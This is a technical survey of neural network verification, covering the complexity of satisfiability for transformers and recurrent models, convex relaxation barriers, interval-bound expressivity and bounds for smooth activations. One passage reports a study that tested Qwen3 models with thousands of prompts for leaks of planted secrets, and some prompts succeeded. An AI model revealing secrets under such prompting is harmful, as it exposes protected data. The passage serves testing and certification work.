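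Training can produce this kind of nonlinear counting, at least in simple cases. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small softmax encoders to recognize texts in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The encoders were at least 99% accurate on texts of up to 500 tokens, the lengths used in training, and at least 94% accurate on texts of 501 to 1,000 tokens. These results do not show that trained networks contain equations that are hard to solve.

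A verifier can still solve many instances of an undecidable problem. C-RASP is a small programming language that theorists use to model transformers. Its programs count tokens and compare the counts. To recognize balanced brackets, for example, a program checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. Verifying C-RASP programs is undecidable, but Jiang, Hague and colleagues translate them into Lustre, a language for embedded controllers, and run existing model checkers on the result (*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, 2026). Learning a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. The proofs apply only to the learned programs. The known translations from transformers into C-RASP require idealized transformers, so these proofs cannot yet be transferred to trained ones.

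### Limits on length and precision

Limiting text length makes satisfiability decidable for any transformer that a computer can run, because there are only finitely many texts to try. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the complexity then depends on how the limit is written, as it does for the repeated ReLU networks of Bournez and colleagues. For the hard-attention encoders, the problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, which makes the query at least as long as the limit, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary.

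Fixed-width arithmetic has a similar effect, because attention over a long text loses information to rounding. If a thousand tokens have equal weight, each weight is 0.001, which rounds to zero in arithmetic with eight binary places. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that a very long accepted text contains a stretch of tokens that can be removed without making the model reject it. So if a model accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the model's description. This puts the problem in NEXPTIME for both hard and softmax attention if the position information is periodic. For arbitrary position information, the problem is still decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard.

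### Unique-hard attention and succinctness

In unique-hard attention, each position copies the vector of the token with the highest score. If several tokens tie, a fixed rule selects the first or the last. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that satisfiability for these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts.

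These problems are decidable even without a limit on length or precision because the attention never averages. A given transformer of this type can therefore produce only finitely many values, however long the text. The undecidability proofs above depend on infinitely many distinct values, which come from token positions in one proof and from averages over ever longer texts in the other.

The hardness proof starts with a transformer that checks a binary counter. In texts of the form 0000a₁#0001a₂#0010a₃#…#1111a₁₆#, the four bits before each symbol aᵢ count from 0 to 15. At each #, the transformer attends to the nearest earlier # and compares the bits before the two. With N bits instead of four, the transformer's size grows only polynomially in N, but the shortest text it accepts has 2ᴺ blocks.

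Bergsträßer and colleagues then restart the counter from zero after each pass and treat the pass as a row of 2ᴺ tiles, with the counter's bits giving each tile's column. An attention head compares a tile with the one in the same column of the previous row by scoring earlier blocks on how many column bits match and breaking ties in favor of the most recent. These rows can represent a Turing machine with 2ᴺ tape cells. If the machine uses its tape as a binary counter with 2ᴺ digits (about a billion for N = 30) and stops only when all of them are 1, the shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ tokens.

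Guessing and checking a counterexample this long is infeasible, but exponential space is still enough to decide whether one exists. One can translate the transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes sequences with operators such as "since" and "until". The formula is at most exponentially larger than the transformer, and deciding whether any text satisfies it takes space polynomial in the formula's length.

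Bergsträßer and colleagues trace the hardness to succinctness, meaning how small a description of a given set of texts can be. A finite automaton reads a text token by token and moves between a fixed list of states. It never visits a state twice while reading its shortest accepted text, so an automaton for the counter texts needs about as many states as the shortest of those texts has tokens. Checking whether an automaton accepts any text takes time polynomial in its size, but this automaton is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. The transformer is hard to verify because its small description encodes a large amount of structure that a verifier has to expand.

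Verifying unique-hard-attention transformers is hard even though they can recognize less than recurrent networks can. A recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size memory after each token, can recognize every set of texts that a finite automaton can. Unique-hard-attention transformers can recognize only some of these sets. For example, they can't tell whether a text consisting only of a's has even length.

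Replacing attention with recurrence would not make the counter texts any easier to verify. A recurrent network with D memory values of k bits each has at most 2ᵏᴰ states, so for N = 30 it would need about a billion bits of memory. Recurrent networks are easier to verify relative to their size, but the larger size cancels this advantage. On tasks that don't need such counters, a recurrent network might be no larger than a transformer, and switching could then make verification easier.

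A smaller change also reduces the complexity of satisfiability. The problem is in NEXPTIME if each token attends only to earlier tokens and ties go to the first match. The attention head that compares neighboring rows would then always return to the first row.

This also explains how satisfiability can be in NEXPTIME for the fixed-width transformers of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange but EXPSPACE-complete here, even for small whole numbers. Their fixed-width model neither restricts attention to earlier tokens nor favors the most recent one. Most language models restrict attention to earlier tokens, but they use softmax. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether fixed-precision softmax transformers can be as succinct.

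### State space models and recurrent networks

State space models, an alternative to transformers, read a text one token at a time. Each layer keeps a memory vector h and updates it by hₜ = G(xₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + u(xₜ), where xₜ is the current token's vector. The matrix G is the same for every token in some versions and depends on the token in others.

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, prove that satisfiability is undecidable for both versions, even at logarithmic precision. Their proof uses Minsky machines, which are programs that can increment, decrement and test for zero each of two counters. The input lists the steps of a supposed run, and the model adds up the changes to each counter and checks each step. One layer retains the previous symbol by computing hₜ = hₜ₋₁/4 + xₜ, which shifts older bits down the binary expansion without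 erasing them.

With a fixed number of bits per value, the complexity differs from that for transformers. A model with L layers, d memory values per layer and b bits per value has L·d·b bits of memory. A search can generate a text symbol by symbol, updating the memory and discarding the text. If the memory returns to an earlier state, the symbols in between were unnecessary, so the search can stop at a length exponential in L·d·b. For two layers, four values per layer and eight bits per value, the search covers texts of up to about 2^64 symbols but has to store only 64 bits of model memory and a counter. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, and it is PSPACE-complete for models whose G depends on the token and that use at least six bits per value.

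The same search fails for a transformer because any later token may attend to any earlier one, so the search has to keep the whole text. This access to the whole past lets unique-hard attention compare each row with the one before it. Alsmann and Lange also give an EXPSPACE upper bound for quantized state space models, but for queries that state the number of bits as an ordinary number. That bound reflects how the query is written, not an ability to look back at earlier tokens.

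Recurrent networks resemble state space models in this respect. Bollig shows that satisfiability is undecidable for ReLU recurrent networks with a sigmoid output. His proof uses these networks to simulate probabilistic automata, which move between states at random. The network's memory holds the probability of each state, and no algorithm can decide whether some text is accepted with probability at least ½. Equivalence is also undecidable for ReLU recurrent language models, according to earlier work that *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reviews. With fixed precision, a recurrent network is a finite automaton, and the search through its memory states works as before.

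| Model | Unlimited length and precision | Query at least as long as the length limit | Fixed number of bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention with position information | undecidable | NP-complete | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Softmax attention without position information | undecidable | in NP | in NEXPTIME |
| Unique-hard attention | EXPSPACE-complete | in NP | EXPSPACE-complete |
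| State space model, G depends on the token | undecidable | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ReLU recurrent network | undecidable | in NP | in PSPACE |

### Robustness queries and questions about every prompt

These theorems have little bearing on the robustness queries that verifiers usually handle. Suppose we want to prove that a transformer still classifies a 20-word film review as positive when each word's vector moves by at most ε. The number of tokens is fixed, so the transformer is a function of a fixed list of numbers, and its input can't encode the long tilings or growing counters used in the theorems' proofs. The difficulty is the arithmetic of attention, and it depends on how tightly a verifier can bound softmax. If an attacker can instead keep each word or replace it with one of four synonyms, there are 5²⁰ versions of the review, a large but finite number (about 95 trillion).

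Length matters for claims about every prompt, such as the claim that no prompt makes a chatbot reveal a password. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies such claims with explicit limits on the length of prompts and answers. Deciding whether some prompt causes a leak is NP-complete. Certifying that none does is the complementary problem, so unless NP equals co-NP, no proof system has a short, quickly checkable proof for every safe model. Certification is probably harder still if the model samples its answers at random and the claim is that each prompt leaks with probability at most, say, 1%. The verifier must then determine, for every prompt, what share of the random choices leads to a leak.

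Feng and Stiller also find a type of transformer that is easy to certify. It has one attention head that covers the whole text, and all earlier layers see only short windows of neighboring tokens. The output is one of two tokens, depending on the sign of β + A/B, where B is the sum of the attention weights, A is the weighted sum of the values and β is a constant. Because B is positive, β + A/B has the same sign as A + βB, which is a sum of contributions from each position. An algorithm can find the worst prompt by maximizing this sum while keeping track of the tokens that overlapping windows share. This takes polynomial time if the windows grow no faster than the logarithm of the text length.

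With two such heads, clearing the denominators produces products of sums, so the best token at one position depends on the tokens elsewhere, and exact certification becomes co-NP-complete. It is also co-NP-complete for two layers with one global head each, even when the two possible outputs are not extremely close. The easy type also has no feed-forward layer after its global head. Language models with many layers of global attention are far from this type, so a designer who wanted easy exact certification would have to give up most of what those layers do.

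A small enough set of prompts can be checked exhaustively. Feng and Stiller planted made-up secrets in two Qwen3 language models and ran 4,096 prompts for each of 48 combinations of secret and model version. At least one prompt revealed the secret in 30 of them. A random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of those 30 cases, and where only one prompt leaks, a tester would need to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it. A 31st combination leaked when they ran the prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time, so even a complete check covers only one way of running the model.

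## Theorems on what networks can express while staying easy to bound

A designer can avoid worst-case hardness by building only networks that a fast method, such as interval bound propagation, can bound tightly. Such networks cannot compute some functions, and several theorems describe which ones. The set of excluded functions depends on the bounding method, the activation function and whether the bounds must be exact or only nearly exact.

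### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved a limit on how tight the bounds from most fast verifiers can be. It applies to every method that replaces each nonlinear operation separately with a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a ReLU, the smallest such region is the triangle, so no method of this kind can give tighter bounds than one that uses the triangle for every neuron and solves the resulting linear programs exactly. The limit covers interval bound propagation, CROWN, and verifiers that work on the dual problem, which approaches the same optimum from the other side.

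Salman and colleagues then measured how loose this best possible bound is, in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. One of their networks was trained to classify handwritten digits and resist attacks, and had two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons. At ε = 0.1, an exact solver with a one-hour time limit showed that the network misclassified, or could be made to misclassify, between 16% and 34% of the test images. The optimal triangle bound showed only that the share was at most 62%, and a faster method of the same kind showed that it was at most 71%.

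For a network of the same shape that had undergone certified training, the exact share was 14.5%, and the two bounds were 17% and 18%. The barrier limits what these methods can prove about a given network, but it has little effect on some networks. Salman and colleagues note that it need not prevent anyone from training networks that are easy to verify.

One way around this limit is to bound each neuron in terms of all its inputs instead of only their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this while still relaxing one neuron at a time, and gets a tighter region than the triangle relaxation.

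### Networks with nearly exact interval bounds

The tightness of a bound depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Consider an example from Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*: a function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two ways to write it as a ReLU network are

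ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

Let x range over [−1, 2]. In the first network, the two terms lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1], so interval bound propagation gives [−1, 2] for their difference. In the second, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2], 1 − ReLU(x) lies in [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU cuts off the negative part, so the result is [0, 1], which is exactly the function's range.

Baader and colleagues prove that such a rewriting always exists, up to a small error. For every continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on each box in the region lie within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. Since a box may be a single point, the network also approximates f to within δ.

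The construction cuts f horizontally into slices of height δ/2 and gives each slice its own subnetwork:

- A grid covers the input region. For every block of grid cells on which f lies above the slice, the subnetwork contains a "bump", a small network that equals 1 on the block and 0 beyond the neighboring grid points.
- The subnetwork adds up its bumps and clips the sum at 1, so its bounds can never exceed the height of the slice.
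- On a box where f stays well above or well below a slice, the bounds for that slice are exact. Only the slices near the minimum and maximum of f on the box can be loose, at most two at each end, so the total error at either end is at most δ.

The theorem implies that, for a trained network, there is another network with almost the same outputs, and interval bounds can prove almost everything about this second network that a complete verifier could prove about the original. A designer who requires tight interval bounds can therefore still approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

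*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to any activation t that can be used to build a function rising from one finite limit to another. Sigmoid and tanh already have this shape, and for ReLU, ELU and softplus the combination t(1 − t(−x)) has it. Multiplying the input by a large constant turns this function into almost a step, and subtracting one such step from another gives the bumps. The paper's list of activations does not include GELU, which is not monotone.

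However, the networks are enormous. For images of 784 pixels, a grid that only halves each pixel's range has 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Wang and colleagues show that there is probably no efficient way to build such networks. Suppose a network's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the task is to estimate the smallest and largest outputs. With a tolerance of ½ the task is trivial, because ½ is an acceptable answer for both. They prove that with any smaller tolerance the task is harder than the NP-complete problems, assuming that NP does not contain co-NP. An efficient way to convert networks into equivalents with tight interval bounds would solve this task, since one pass of interval bound propagation through the new network would give the answer. Converting a network is therefore about as hard as verifying it.

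### Functions that rule out exact bounds

Interval bound propagation cannot verify some very simple functions unless the small error δ is allowed. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider a network that should output a positive number near 0 and a negative number near −2 and 2. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so the regions around them don't overlap at any radius below 1. They prove that no ReLU network lets interval bound propagation confirm the signs at every radius below 1.

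The obvious candidate is 1 − |x|, which a network can compute as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Its signs are correct at every radius r below 1, but interval bound propagation can prove this only for r below ½. On [−r, r], each ReLU term ranges over [0, r], and interval bound propagation subtracts both maxima even though no input reaches both. Its lower bound is therefore 1 − 2r, whereas the true minimum is 1 − r.

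A steeper network does better:

1 − k·ReLU(x − c) − k·ReLU(−x − c), with c = 1 − 1/k.

This function stays at 1 until |x| reaches c and then drops to 0 at |x| = 1. Interval bounds now prove the sign around 0 up to a radius of 1 − 1/(2k), which is 0.95 for k = 10 and 0.995 for k = 100. The radius approaches 1 as k grows but never reaches it.

The general proof uses the fact that any network with the right signs must output 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that when a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the interval bounds on some smaller interval strictly between them include that output. Here the smaller interval lies inside the region where the network should be provably positive, but its bounds include 0, so they cannot prove that the network is positive there.

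This theorem explains little of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, though they offer it as an explanation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, certified accuracy was then about 60% and ordinary accuracy more than 95%. In the example, k = 100 loses only half a percent of the radius, and Baader and colleagues' 2019 theorem shows that such losses can be made arbitrarily small.

A stronger limit holds for networks with a single hidden layer. Suppose the points 2, 4, 6 and so on have alternating labels, and the network outputs exactly 1 or −1 at each. At a radius of ½, interval bounds cannot prove any ReLU network with one hidden layer robust on a set of nine or more such points. At a radius of α, the proof is impossible for 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. One hidden layer is enough to classify any number of these points robustly, but there is no later layer to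 clip the values that interval bounds wrongly include.

The impossibility theorem for three points extends to bounded monotone activations such as sigmoid and tanh, but not to the absolute value. A neuron that computes |x| in a single step has the exact bounds [0, r] on [−r, r], so 1 − |x| becomes provable at every radius below 1. In Mirman and colleagues' preliminary experiments, though, activations of this type did not make networks easier to train or verify.

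Linear bounds can handle |x| even when it consists of two ReLUs, but they fail on a function of two inputs. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) with exact triangle bounds on every box. The usual network for it is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y range over [0, 1], then x − y ranges over [−1, 1] and the upper edge of the triangle is (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound on the output is therefore (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1, where the true maximum of x and y is 1.

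Other ReLU networks for max(x, y) do no better in general. A finite ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many linear pieces, so somewhere on the line x = y there is a small square in which every neuron either switches exactly on that line or does not switch at all. Baader and colleagues show that, inside this square, all the neurons can be merged into a single ReLU(x − y) plus an affine function without loosening the triangle bounds. The result is the network above, rescaled, with the same error. Yet max(x, y) increases in both inputs, so its values at two corners of a box give its exact range. Interval bound propagation would compute this range if the maximum were a basic operation of the network.

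The table shows whether every function of a given kind can be expressed by a ReLU network with exact bounds on all boxes. All the functions are continuous and consist of finitely many linear pieces.

| Bounding method | Monotone, one input | Convex, one input | Any shape, one input | max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | yes | no | no | no |
| CROWN with a fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
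| Triangle | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| All neurons of a layer jointly | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These impossibility theorems assume exact real numbers. On a computer, [-1, 1] contains only finitely many floating-point numbers, and *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact interval bounds are then possible for every function, once its values are rounded to floating-point numbers. In the three-point example, the largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so a large but finite k covers nearly all the remaining radii. The theorem applies to ReLU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activations, and even to the identity, because rounding errors keep floating-point "affine" layers from being exactly affine. If a robust classifier exists for a task, some network makes the same predictions and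 can be proven robust with interval bounds. But a single 32-bit pixel has about two billion possible values between −1 and 1, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size is enough.

### What relaxing several neurons at once recovers

A multi-neuron relaxation describes the joint behavior of several neurons instead of giving each its own triangle. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that this solves the problem with max(x, y). The network y + ReLU(x − y) has one undecided neuron, with output c, and passes y along unchanged. A relaxation that considers c and y together can use the constraint c ≤ 1 − y, which holds on [0, 1]² because neither input exceeds 1. This bounds the output c + y by 1, its true maximum. Repeating the step, as in max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃), gives exact bounds for the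 maximum of any number of inputs.

No convex relaxation is exact for every network, however. Mao and colleagues give a small example with two inputs in [−1, 1] and two hidden neurons,

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

followed by the output |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which later ReLU layers compute. The input (−1, −1) gives (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). When both neurons are on, their sum is at most 1, so no input produces (1, 1). But (1, 1) lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), and any convex region that contains those two points must contain it as well. The output at (1, 1) would be 0, while the true minimum is 1. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time, however tightly, can therefore prove only a lower bound of 0 or less. Multiplying the output weights by a constant makes the error as large as one likes.

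Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem, because extra layers that pass values along unchanged can separate the two halves of such a network. Mao and colleagues prove that for any fixed fraction of the layers less than one, there is a network that even the tightest relaxation of that many layers at once can't bound exactly. They call this the universal convex barrier and extend it to sigmoid and tanh. A complete verifier based on relaxations must therefore also split the verification into cases, as branch and bound does. The worst-case number of cases is never higher with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation than with single-neuron relaxations, and in one example it is exponentially lower.

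Mao and colleagues also prove that every continuous piecewise-linear function has a ReLU network that this relaxation bounds exactly on a given region. The proof clips the network's output at the function's true minimum and maximum on that region, so building the network requires already knowing the bounds that verification is meant to find. The same clipping makes even interval bounds exact on one fixed region. Mao and colleagues contrast their result with the impossibility theorem for max(x, y), which is about exact bounds on every box. The network for max(x, y) is better evidence for multi-neuron relaxations because their joint bounds on it are exact on every box without clipping.

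### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes. Suppose each of a digit classifier's ten scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, meaning that changing every pixel by at most ε changes the score by at most ε. If the score for seven leads every other score by more than 2ε, no such change can alter the label, so the verifier doesn't need to propagate bounds through the network. A designer can guarantee this constant by requiring the absolute values of the weights in each row of every weight matrix to sum to at most 1 (a limit on the matrix's ∞-norm) and using activations that never increase distances.

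*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) cites a 2018 result that ReLU networks cannot even approximate |x| under these limits, although ReLU meets the condition on activations. The usual formula, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two output weights of 1, and reducing each to 1/2, so that they sum to 1, gives |x|/2.

Adding layers does not let the network compute |x| exactly. To do so, its output would need slope −1 to the left of 0 and slope 1 to the right. The absolute output weights sum to at most 1, and each neuron's slope lies between −1 and 1. The output can therefore have slope 1 or −1 only if every neuron it uses does too, and its slope can change sign at 0 only if each of those neurons' slopes does. A ReLU neuron with a nonzero slope on both sides of 0 is active on both sides, so it passes on its input unchanged, and the slope of that input must also change sign at 0. The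 same reasoning applies to each earlier layer, back to the first, where every neuron's input is a straight line wx + b, whose slope is constant.

Sorting activations avoid this loss. MaxMin takes two numbers and outputs the larger and then the smaller. From x and −x it produces |x| and −|x|, and the output layer can select the first with a weight of 1. MaxMin only rearranges its inputs, so it never flattens a slope to zero as ReLU does for negative inputs. GroupSort generalizes MaxMin by sorting groups of any fixed size. It can also reproduce ReLU, as *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes, since ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0.

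*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that weight-limited networks with MaxMin can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 while keeping their own Lipschitz constant at or below 1. They may need many layers, though. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) reports that two layers were enough for some simple test functions when the network sorted a whole layer at once, while pairwise sorting took several. Outside verification, *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) applies one of these approximation results, with an explicit error bound, to solving partial differential equations numerically.

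The disadvantage of coordinate-by-coordinate activations can grow with the input dimension. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) considers inputs of d bits, labeled by a rule that depends only on how many bits are 1. For any such rule that produces more than one label, there is a dataset on which standard Lipschitz networks can certify a radius of at most 1/(2d), whereas other Lipschitz classifiers achieve a radius that does not shrink with d.

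The logical "or" of d bits shows where the difference comes from. A single neuron that averages the bits outputs 0 when all are 0 and 1/d when exactly one is 1. With the threshold halfway between, changing every input by 1/(2d) is enough to reach it. For 784 pixels, that is a radius of about 0.0006. The maximum of the bits is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, which allows a radius of ½. Ten layers of MaxMin can compute this maximum for 784 inputs by repeatedly comparing values in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair.

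### Finding such a network by training

Proving that a suitable network exists does not show how to train one. Baader and colleagues acknowledged this about their 2019 theorem, noting that if training fails to produce an accurate network with tight interval bounds, either the network was too small or the optimizer did not find the right weights.

The number of networks that represent a function and can be bounded exactly may also matter for training. A one-layer ReLU network can represent a convex function of one input with ten corners and a flat bottom by using one neuron for each corner. Each neuron can switch on either to the left or to the right of its corner, which gives 1,024 arrangements. Baader and colleagues proved in 2023 that the triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, whereas CROWN with a fixed lower slope of 0 is exact for only one. They therefore expect training with tighter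 relaxations to reach better networks if the optimization problems can be solved.

So far, training on interval bounds has usually given better results than training on tighter bounds, although interval bounds are exact for the fewest functions. Baader and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the training loss, which under tighter relaxations can jump or change too sharply when the weights change slightly. Mao and colleagues suggest training on multi-neuron relaxations but leave practical algorithms to future work.

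With Lipschitz-limited networks, too, the version with the strongest theorem is not always the easiest to train. The approximation theorem for MaxMin applies to networks whose weights have a limited ∞-norm. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* reports that networks often train more easily when the limit is on the 2-norm, which measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. In its experiments, these networks approximated every Lipschitz function tried, but it was still unknown whether they always can.

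## Measured bounds for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and gated activations

In linear bound propagation, the upper line for an undecided ReLU is always the top edge of the triangle. For a curved activation, the verifier has to construct both the upper and lower lines from the curve, and their quality strongly affects how many properties it can prove.

### Enclosing a curve between two lines

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds the curve of an activation function with chords and tangents. A chord joins two points of the curve, and a tangent touches it at one point. Where the curve is concave (bends downward), the chord between the ends of the interval lies below it and every tangent lies above it. Where the curve is convex, the reverse holds. The sigmoid is concave for positive inputs.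 On [0, 2] it rises from 0.5 to 0.881, so the chord between the endpoints is a valid lower line and the tangent at z = 1 is a valid upper line. The area between them is 0.08.

Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped, with an inflection point at 0 where they change from convex to concave. If the interval [l, u] contains 0, the upper line starts on the curve at the left end and touches the curve again at some point d on the concave side. The verifier finds d by binary search, as the point where the line and the curve have the same slope:

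(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ′(d).

If d lies beyond the right end of the interval, the verifier uses the chord instead. The lower line is the mirror image, starting at the right end and touching the curve on the convex side.

On [−2, 2] the sigmoid rises from 0.119 to 0.881. The equation gives d ≈ 0.917 and a slope of 0.204, so the upper line is 0.204z + 0.527 and the lower line is 0.204z + 0.473. They enclose an area of 0.22. ReLU's triangle on the same interval has an area of 2, and CROWN's two lines enclose an area of 4 because it replaces the triangle's two lower edges with a single line.

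This comparison favors the sigmoid because its output rises by only 0.76 on this interval, while ReLU's rises by 2. The table therefore divides each area by the function's rise.

| Interval | Sigmoid, two lines | ReLU, triangle | ReLU, two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 0.29 | 1 | 2 |
| [−20, 20] | 26 | 10 | 20 |

Two lines fit the sigmoid well near 0, where it is almost straight, but badly over a long interval, where it looks like a step. Wide intervals tend to occur at large perturbation radii and in the later layers of deep networks, because bounds usually loosen from layer to layer.

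### GELU, Swish and SwiGLU

GELU and Swish dip below zero before they rise, so their values at the ends of an interval don't always bound the values in between. On [−2, 0], GELU equals −0.046 at one end and 0 at the other, but it falls to −0.17 near z = −0.75. Even interval bound propagation must account for this minimum.

GELU has two inflection points. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) describes it as concave below −√2, convex between −√2 and √2, and concave above √2, so an interval can span all three regions. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to two cases. An interval on one side of zero contains at most one inflection point, so the method for S-shaped curves applies. If the interval contains zero, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is a tangent. The verifier draws a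 tangent from each end of the interval, and any tangent that touches the curve between their two points of contact is a valid lower line.

For SwiGLU, the verifier has to bound a product as well as bounding Swish between two lines. Shi and colleagues derive adjustable bounds for products but do not test a SwiGLU network. The closest models in their experiments are LSTMs, recurrent networks whose gates multiply a sigmoid by another value.

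### Optimizing the slopes

A verifier can usually choose among many valid lines. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], every tangent to the curve between z = 0.917 and z = 2 is a valid upper line, with slopes from 0.204 down to 0.105. Many verifiers use the lines that enclose the least area at each neuron, but these don't always give the best bound on the network's output.

In the earlier example with two ReLU neurons, lower lines with slope 0 and slope 1 enclose the same area, but slope 0 gives the output's true minimum of 0, while slope 1 gives a lower bound of −2. Zhang and colleagues' rule sets the slope to 1 whenever a neuron's interval extends at least as far above zero as below it, so it gives the worse bound here.

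*Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) searches for better lines by optimizing the output bound itself, for sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds a complete ReLU verifier on the same idea, using a bounding method that later papers call α-CROWN. This method repeatedly computes the output bound and adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent to tighten it. Every slope in the allowed range gives a correct bound, so the verifier can stop optimizing after any step.

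Optimized slopes can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the full triangles. Verifiers usually compute each neuron's input range once and keep it fixed while they solve the linear program. But in α-CROWN, a better slope in an early layer also narrows the ranges of later neurons, which shrinks their triangles. This is consistent with the limit that Salman and colleagues proved, because their best possible bound also uses linear programs to compute the hidden neurons' ranges. According to Xu and colleagues, the gradient method can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

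With smooth activations, every change of slope raises the question of whether the line still stays on the correct side of the curve. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, solve this with a method called SLiR. For any slope m, they shift the line up just far enough to clear the curve f. The required offset is

b(m) = the maximum of f(z) − mz over the interval.

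For sigmoid, tanh and ELU, a formula gives the few points where this maximum can occur. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2] with slope m = 0.2, the maximum is at z = 0.96 and the upper line is 0.2z + 0.531. GELU and similar functions have no such formula, so SLiR first encloses the curve between two piecewise-linear functions. It does this only once, and finding the offset for a new slope then only requires checking the ends of the segments.

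Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN on the same trained networks and digit images. For a network with Mish, an activation similar to Swish, α-CROWN proved 6 images robust and SLiR proved 66. α-CROWN has no specific bounds for Mish, so it breaks the function into elementary ones, each of which adds error. For GELU, which has hand-designed linear bounds in α-CROWN, the counts were much closer, at 70 and 75. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* also reports that a tighter GELU relaxation helped at first but made almost no difference once the slopes were optimized. Better linear bounds for GELU may therefore bring little further gain, while a less common activation can look almost unverifiable just because nobody has written good bounds for it.

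### Splitting a neuron that stays curved

When even optimized lines are too loose, the verifier has to split neurons. On [−2, 2], one split at 0 reduces the area of ReLU's triangle from 2 to 0. The same split reduces the sigmoid's total area only from 0.22 to 0.16. Four equal pieces reduce it to 0.037, and eight to about 0.009.

The remaining error affects whether the verifier can finish. ReLU networks split into finitely many linear cases. Xu and colleagues show that bound propagation alone can still fail on a fully split network, because it doesn't detect contradictory cases. If one neuron receives x and another x − 1, no input can turn the first off and the second on, but bound propagation may still report a possible violation in this empty case. They prove that the verifier is complete if a linear program detects such cases. With smooth activations, splitting can in principle prove any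 property that holds with some margin, but it may go on forever if the margin is zero, which δ-robust verification avoids. PyRAT's developers accordingly describe their verifier as complete only for ReLU-based networks, although it also supports sigmoid and softmax (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

Smooth neurons can also need many more cases than ReLUs. Splitting thirty ReLUs gives at most about a billion cases, while cutting thirty sigmoids into four pieces each gives about 10¹⁸. A sigmoid neuron also adds some error on every interval, however short, while a ReLU adds none if its input can't change sign.

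### What branching on smooth neurons achieves

GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, applies branch and bound to general nonlinear operations, so it has to choose both which neuron to split and where to split it.

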